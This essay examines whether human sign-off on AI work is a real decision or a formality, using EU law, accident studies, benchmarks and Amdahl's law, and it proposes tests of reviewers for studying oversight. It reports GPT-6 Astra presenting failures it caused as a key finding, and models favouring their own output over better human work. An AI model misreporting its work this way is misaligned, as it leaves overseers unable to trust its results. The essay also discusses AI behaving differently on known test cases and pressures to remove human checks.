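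Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it and on which experts often disagree. The dosing decision falls somewhere in between, because trials inform it but the judgement about frail patients depends mostly on people thinking it through.

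He also points out that we usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get. A senior doctor who accepts a junior doctor's table relies partly on knowing the junior doctor. The hospital could get something comparable for an AI by mixing in old trials whose results it has already extracted by hand and counting the AI's errors on them. This would measure the AI's error rate for extraction, as long as the new trials resemble the old ones and the AI doesn't treat the test cases differently. It would reveal much less about how well the AI judges whether a trial applies to frail patients, because the hospital has no answer key for that.

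## How can a real human decision be told from a formality?

A doctor's signature on a guideline shows who is accountable for it, but not whether the doctor weighed the evidence or just approved what the AI had produced. European courts and regulators have had to tell the two apart because EU law sets stricter rules for automated decisions, and a company could otherwise escape those rules by having a person sign at the end.

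### A credit score and a refused loan

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a decision split between a computer and a lender. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information, and that its clients made the decisions.

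Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. By SCHUFA's account, nobody had made such a decision, because its automated system only produced a score and the lender's decision to refuse wasn't automated.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the score was plainly automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

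The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made the decision. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. Dividing the work would have taken away OQ's right to an explanation without anybody breaking the law. The hospital could end up in the same position if a patient asked why the dose had changed and the doctor could only point to the AI's table.

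The ruling doesn't ban credit scoring. An automated decision is still lawful if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explained that the German court then had to decide whether German law contained such an exception.

The Court built on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

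Neither ruling specifies how often a bank must depart from the score before the decision counts as its own. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A high rate of agreement with the score is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose the score is wrong about two of 100 applicants, and two loan officers each follow it in 98 cases. The first officer departs from it in exactly the two cases where it is wrong, and so corrects both errors. The second departs from it in two cases picked at random, and almost certainly corrects neither.

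### Exemptions for small tasks

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk of each use, comes closer to the proposal because it treats some narrow tasks more leniently. It sets requirements for a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 6(3) lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, exempt a system with a listed use if the system does only certain limited kinds of work.

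The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret all four conditions for these exemptions narrowly. A system needs to meet only one of them, but it must also not materially influence the outcome of the decision.

| Exempt kind of work | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
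| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing an official to the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for that claim |

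None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. So a company in SCHUFA's position couldn't use Article 6(3) by describing its score as preparation for the bank's decision.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the AI Act's high-risk requirements either, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends the system for, which a reviewer doesn't change. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were grounds for exemption, a company could avoid all the requirements by meeting one of them. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

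The most important rule for the proposal covers AI systems that work together. Suppose one tool extracts qualifications from job applications, another compares them with the job description, and a third turns the comparison into a shortlist. The first tool might qualify for an exemption by itself, but if the tools' joint output materially influences who gets the job, the European Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system. The same applies to teams of AI agents. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't shape or feed the outputs that influence the decision.

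This is a sensible way to judge divided work. The AI Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the hospital's extraction job fits that description. Yet a table with no column for excluded patients could settle the dosing question before the doctor reads anything. The extraction looks harmless on its own, and its influence shows only when someone looks at how the doctor uses the table.

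The provider assesses its own system before selling it, though, so Article 6(3) is mostly a test of design. The SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, depended on what lenders did with the score. A system could pass the Article 6(3) test and still fail the SCHUFA one if busy staff came to treat its "supplementary information" as the answer.

The European Commission also expects providers of general-purpose AI to describe the purpose of their systems consistently. If a company markets its model as suitable for almost anything, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't keep the model out of the high-risk category.

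The hospital's guideline probably falls outside these rules, since medical guidelines aren't among the listed uses and Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about particular individuals. But a program that calculates doses for individual patients could count as a medical device. If the law required an outside body to assess it, the program would be high-risk however narrow its task, because Article 6(3) doesn't cover regulated products.

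The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted one by early December. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk rules this year, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

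### When oversight is only on paper

Requiring a person to review an AI's work could even make things worse. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to do. They also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. For example, Austria's job service described its algorithm for rating job seekers as a "second opinion" for staff. If a rating is wrong, the agency can say that a staff member made the final decision.

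People can sometimes do this work. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people with AI help gave the right answer on about a fifth of the items the AI got wrong. But a safeguard that misses about four errors in five is a poor reason to approve a system that would otherwise be too risky to use. Working conditions can make oversight worse. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

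Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A hospital could likewise test whether its doctors catch an algorithm's errors before it counts their review as a safeguard.

Ineffective oversight also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person overseeing an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But blaming the overseer for a failure they had little power to prevent protects the technology and its makers.

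One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers had left them without the information they needed, and its managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that night.

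Rules can assign this kind of blame in advance. Elish describes how regulators certified aircraft autopilots in the years around the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Regulators counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilots a set amount of time to take over. Any failure after that was attributed to the pilots, even though decades of research had found that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. A software supplier's contract with the hospital could similarly make the doctor responsible for verifying every output, so that any error that reached a patient would be the doctor's by definition.

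Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it hadn't delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. If that is right, people are most likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to step in, and requiring their signature creates that appearance.

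These few well-known accidents show how the wrong person can be blamed when everyone is following the rules, but not how often this happens. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### Why someone should still be responsible

It is still worth having a responsible person, because someone harmed by a decision can ask that person for reasons, argue with them and get them to change their mind. Even when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, the GDPR gives people the right to have a human look at the case, to give their own view and to contest the result. OQ was told her score, but she had nobody who could both explain the refusal and reverse it.

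Responsibility also affects how people work. A doctor who will have to defend the new dose has a reason to check it and a strong argument for being given time to do it. The decision is partly a value judgment, and patients may reasonably want someone answerable to them to make that judgment, even if an AI would have chosen the same dose.

Without the doctor, nobody would look at the result before it reached the ward, and the AI would be no more accurate.

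But these are arguments for making people responsible for what they control. The doctor can answer for the judgement about frail patients. The hospital should answer for how it divided the task and how much time it allowed. The supplier should answer for whether the software extracts numbers as accurately as promised. Elish objects to leaving all the responsibility with whoever signed last.

### Testing the doctor's decision

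No regulator has an official test for telling a real decision from a formality, but the legal cases and the accidents point to three questions about whoever signs:

1. Does the person have relevant information that the AI didn't supply?
2. Does the person have the time and the authority to refuse?
3. Is there a record of the person departing from the AI when it was wrong?

For the hospital doctor, the independent information would be the trial reports and knowledge of the hospital's own patients. Access to the reports isn't enough if the doctor never reads them. The hospital could check by asking the doctor which patients the trials left out. If the doctor can answer only by consulting the AI's table, they are like the operators at Three Mile Island, who could see only what the instruments showed them. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe "proper" human review in a similar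 way. When an AI system has flagged a completed decision as unusual, the reviewer should consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the AI's result.

Whether the doctor has enough time is easier to check. If comparing the extracted numbers with six trial reports takes an afternoon and the hospital allows twenty minutes between clinics, the signature is a formality, however good the doctor is. Authority depends partly on how easy it is to refuse. A doctor who can approve the guideline with one click but has to justify a refusal to the head of department will feel pressure to approve it. Refusing is easier in a hospital than in an aircraft in one respect, because the current dose stays in force until somebody changes it, so the doctor doesn't need to have a better answer ready.

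The record matters because the first two conditions aren't sufficient. The radiologists who worked with an AI had the X-ray in front of them and were free to ignore the AI's predictions, but seeing those predictions didn't make their diagnoses more accurate on average.

A short record can mislead, though. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor catches 60% of its errors without ever overruling a correct result. The doctor then departs from the AI in 6% of cases, so the chance of no departures at all in $n$ independent cases is

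$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.60)^n = 0.94^n$$

After 20 cases, there is a 29% chance that a good reviewer will have agreed with the AI every time, so complete agreement wouldn't be unusual. After 100 cases the chance is 0.2%, and complete agreement would be a strong sign that the doctor was approving everything, unless the AI was much more accurate than the hospital thought.

A hospital changes so few dosing guidelines that collecting 100 cases would take decades. It could learn faster by planting errors in practice versions of the AI's results and counting how many the doctor finds. If the doctor catches 5 out of 20, the estimated correction rate is 25%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 10% to 50%. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing group of patients. The hospital should also count how often the doctor rejects correct results, since a doctor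 who rejects everything would catch every error.

If the doctor fails any part of the test, the hospital can supply what is missing, such as more time or direct access to the evidence. Otherwise, it should accept that the AI is in effect choosing the dose and apply the safeguards it would want if no doctor were involved. The Court took the same approach with SCHUFA, holding the scoring to the rules for automated decisions without telling banks to ignore the score.

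## What does it cost to keep people at the integration step?

Keeping people at the integration step takes more time. It also improves the hospital's accuracy if people are still better than AI at putting results together, and reduces it if AI has become better.

### Are people still better at it?

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.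 That would be a serious fault in a model that combined results and had to choose between its own draft and a doctor's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of this kind of failure from the previous round, in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, which limits how much text they can process or produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The count may well have been right, but anyone putting the results together should have asked why so many answers were missing.

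The best models in that October round averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch AI had also dropped the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will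 improve on them.

Models do far better when a program can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models succeed half the time on such tasks when the work would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the lengths would change by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

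Work inside a company lies somewhere between these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks assigned by staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate.

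*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures like these with forecasts based on METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times what agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times what they manage inside Google. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. But you'd expect a gap in this direction if real work depends on context that METR's self-contained tasks leave out.

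None of these tests compared how well people and AI combine the same separate results. They do suggest that people are still better at judging which results matter, though by a shrinking margin. OpenAI's researchers seem unsure how long this lead will last. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

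### How a human step limits speed

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Let $f$ be the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long it took before, and let $k$ be how many times faster AI does it. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, people's part still takes $1-f$ and the AI's part now takes $f/k$. The whole job is therefore faster by a factor of

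$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, $S$ can't exceed $1/(1-f)$. If people keep 20% of the work, the whole can't go more than five times faster.

| Share people keep | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Suppose revising the dosing guideline used to take 100 hours, of which the doctor spent 20 combining the results and deciding. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 28 hours, and the doctor accounts for 71% of it. Doubling the AI's speed again would save only four more hours, while halving the doctor's time would save ten. A manager who wants guidelines sooner will therefore look to cut the doctor's 20 hours, even though those hours are the safeguard.

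The law assumes that the human part stays the same size. That part may grow, because AI output needs checking that the doctor's own work didn't. With ten extra hours of checking, the job takes 38 hours and the gain falls from 3.6 times to 2.6. Or it may shrink, if a better model leaves fewer problems to sort out. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. This was a pilot on a task with an easily measured result, so it is weak evidence about decisions like the doctor's.

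Hiring more doctors only partly removes the limit. Ten doctors can work on ten guidelines at once, but they can't finish one guideline ten times faster, because someone still has to understand all of it.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Software teams met this problem early. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times were 91% longer. They completed only 21% more tasks, and Faros AI found no clear improvement at the company level. These are correlations, and the teams that used AI heavily may have differed in other ways. Still, the results fit what Amdahl's law predicts when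 writing code gets faster but reviewing it doesn't.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses a podcast as an example of the same shift. If AI learns to write better interview questions than the staff can, the hard part becomes understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

The amount of work that agents do at OpenAI suggests that people can follow little of it. In October, the agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). A researcher who spent eight hours a day reviewing would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent activity. Much of that activity is probably waiting or repetition that nobody needs to read. But the researcher can still only sample the work or look at the end result, so putting the results together becomes hard to distinguish from just approving them.

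Readers of AI-written mathematics bear some of the burden. In October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and more fixes followed later that month.

So far, the human steps don't seem to have stopped AI research from speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this as METR seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check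 this. The human steps could also impose a limit that research hasn't reached yet. If the 1.9 figure measured the speed of research as a whole, people could still be doing up to half of the original work, and this would start to limit acceleration only as the rate approached 2 times the historical one.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Someone will want to remove a person who slows the work down. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect this.

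The first cost is economic. An AI that acts on its own answer doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it. In stock trading, where prices change within milliseconds, a program that needed approval for each trade would lose to one that didn't. A company that keeps a person at this step pays a salary and acts more slowly, so its competitors have a reason to remove the person from their own process before it does.

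The second reason, which would apply even without competition, is that choosing its own actions can make a system more intelligent, because it can also choose what to learn from. It can decide which document to read next, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more effort. An AI that can request a trial's appendix when a number looks odd will extract better results than one that has to work from whatever the hospital gave it. So even developers who only want better answers will end up training agents.

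Developments since Gwern published the essay in 2016 mostly support both reasons. Developers now train their leading models to choose their own steps in long tasks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

The argument about intelligence supports giving AI some freedom within a task, but it doesn't follow that the AI needs authority over the result. The hospital can let its model search every trial report and rerun its own calculations without letting it change a prescription. This is close to Drexler's answer that a service can be very good at a bounded job without taking part in any other decision. But the hospital loses some of the protection it got by withholding context from the model.

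The economic argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking autonomy is wise. It is weakest where mistakes are expensive or where a rule binds every competitor. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, for example, and no airline can undercut the others by using fewer. The argument is also weak as long as the person improves the result, because a company that removes a good integrator gets its work sooner, but the work is worse. This last reply will lose force if the kind of lead Epoch AI measured disappears.

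### Losing the skill to judge the whole

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described another drawback in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the parts that the designers couldn't automate. Operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks are difficult, and automation removes the practice that would prepare operators for them.

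Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, as does the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly. People learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing what happens, which they can't do if they only watch. The first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training.

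This problem is acute for the proposal because it gives AI the tasks on which integrators learn their trade. A senior doctor knows that trial reports can bury exclusions in an appendix, probably from having missed one as a junior doctor extracting results by hand. If AI does all the extraction, the hospital will have a capable integrator for perhaps 20 years, but that doctor's successor will have seen only finished tables.

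Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before it arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign the doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. If AI caused most of it, experts can lose some of their skill within months.

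Randomised experiments have mostly tested whether people learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

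How the AI helps seems to matter. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This evidence is enough to make a hospital cautious, though it doesn't show that doctors who stop extracting trial data will become worse at judging a guideline.

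The obvious remedy is to have people keep doing some of the subtasks, and Amdahl's law gives the added time. If doctors do a tenth of the AI's extraction, calculation and drafting by hand, that adds 8 hours to their 20, and the revision takes 35 hours instead of 28. The hospital can also use this work as an answer key for measuring the AI's errors.

### Directing research that nobody can judge

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that practice won't help if nobody had the skill to begin with. He was responding to a popular plan for making advanced AI safe, which is to have AI do the research on how to align it. OpenAI gives this plan as one reason for automating research, and its earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) notes that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment.

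In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares the people giving the orders to a client who hires an expert without understanding the job. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To hand over research, people have to say what they want and recognise it when they get it.
2. Alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, and about which existing work brings one closer.
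3. People will therefore tend to accept work that looks convincing, whether or not it solves the problem.
4. A faster or more capable AI will produce more of this work without making people better at judging it.

This can happen even if the AI is honest. In an earlier example of Wentworth's, someone asks an AI for a cheap and simple fusion generator and gets one that works, but anyone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The AI would have said so if asked, but the user didn't know to ask.

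Dividing the work doesn't solve this. Someone who doesn't understand the problem can't choose the right subtasks, and will find it even harder to combine the answers. In the hospital, this would be like having a manager with no medical training set the dose from the four outputs.

One reply is that judging work is often easier than producing it. Most people can tell that a bridge has collapsed without being able to build one. But as Carlsmith's essay suggests, this helps more with research that experiments can test than with conceptual work. People could also use AI to learn the subject before relying on it to do the research, but they would need some way to notice when it taught them something wrong.

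Wentworth's objection means the proposal would take more human time, because people who put alignment research together have to understand the problem themselves, however many subtasks AI finishes quickly. It doesn't support handing the integration to AI, since nobody could then judge the integrator either.

### When the delay is worth it

Whether to wait for a person depends on what the wait can prevent. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI's result contains a serious error, $r$ the correction rate, $L$ the loss if the error gets through, and $C$ the cost of the review, including the delay. Ignoring the correct results that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the review is worth having if

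$$q \cdot r \cdot L > C$$

A firm can estimate most of this. Suppose an online shop's AI makes a serious error in 2% of its changes, and a reviewer catches a fifth of them, about the rate Shi and colleagues measured for people with AI help. A review then prevents one serious error per 250 changes. If a bad change to the website costs \$10,000, each review is worth \$40, which is less than half an hour of an engineer's time costs. If the change moves the whole customer database and an error could cost \$50 million, a review is worth \$200,000, so the shop should wait for a good review. But the firm will count only losses it expects to pay for. A lender that wrongly refuses a borrower may lose very little, so without a law or the threat of a lawsuit, it has little reason to slow down for the borrower's sake.

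An AI laboratory that restricted its frontier agents to small subtasks would also expect to fall behind competitors that didn't. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to its frontier agents. The risk of falling behind makes it rational for a laboratory to want a slowdown without starting one alone. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown even as the company automates more of its research. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Those decisions are few compared with the thousands of experiments behind them, so keeping people in charge of them takes little time, provided they understand enough of the experiments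 to decide well.

A government can make every laboratory or lender wait, so that none of them falls behind its domestic competitors. It should also count harm to people who aren't customers. Citizens can question and vote out an official who makes a decision, but not an AI, which gives a government a reason to wait that isn't in the formula. This accountability matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse or that trade one group's interests against another's, such as whom to imprison or when to use force. Such decisions usually take weeks or months anyway, so a few days of human work adds little delay.

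But waiting can do harm too. Suppose the new dose would prevent four serious bleeds a month across a region, and there is a 5% chance that the guideline contains an error that would cause 300 strokes before anybody noticed. A review that catches a fifth of such errors prevents three strokes on average. If the review takes a week, the delay allows about one bleed, so the review is worthwhile. If the guideline first sits in a queue for three months, the delay allows about 12, and the people affected should decide whether preventing three strokes justifies that.
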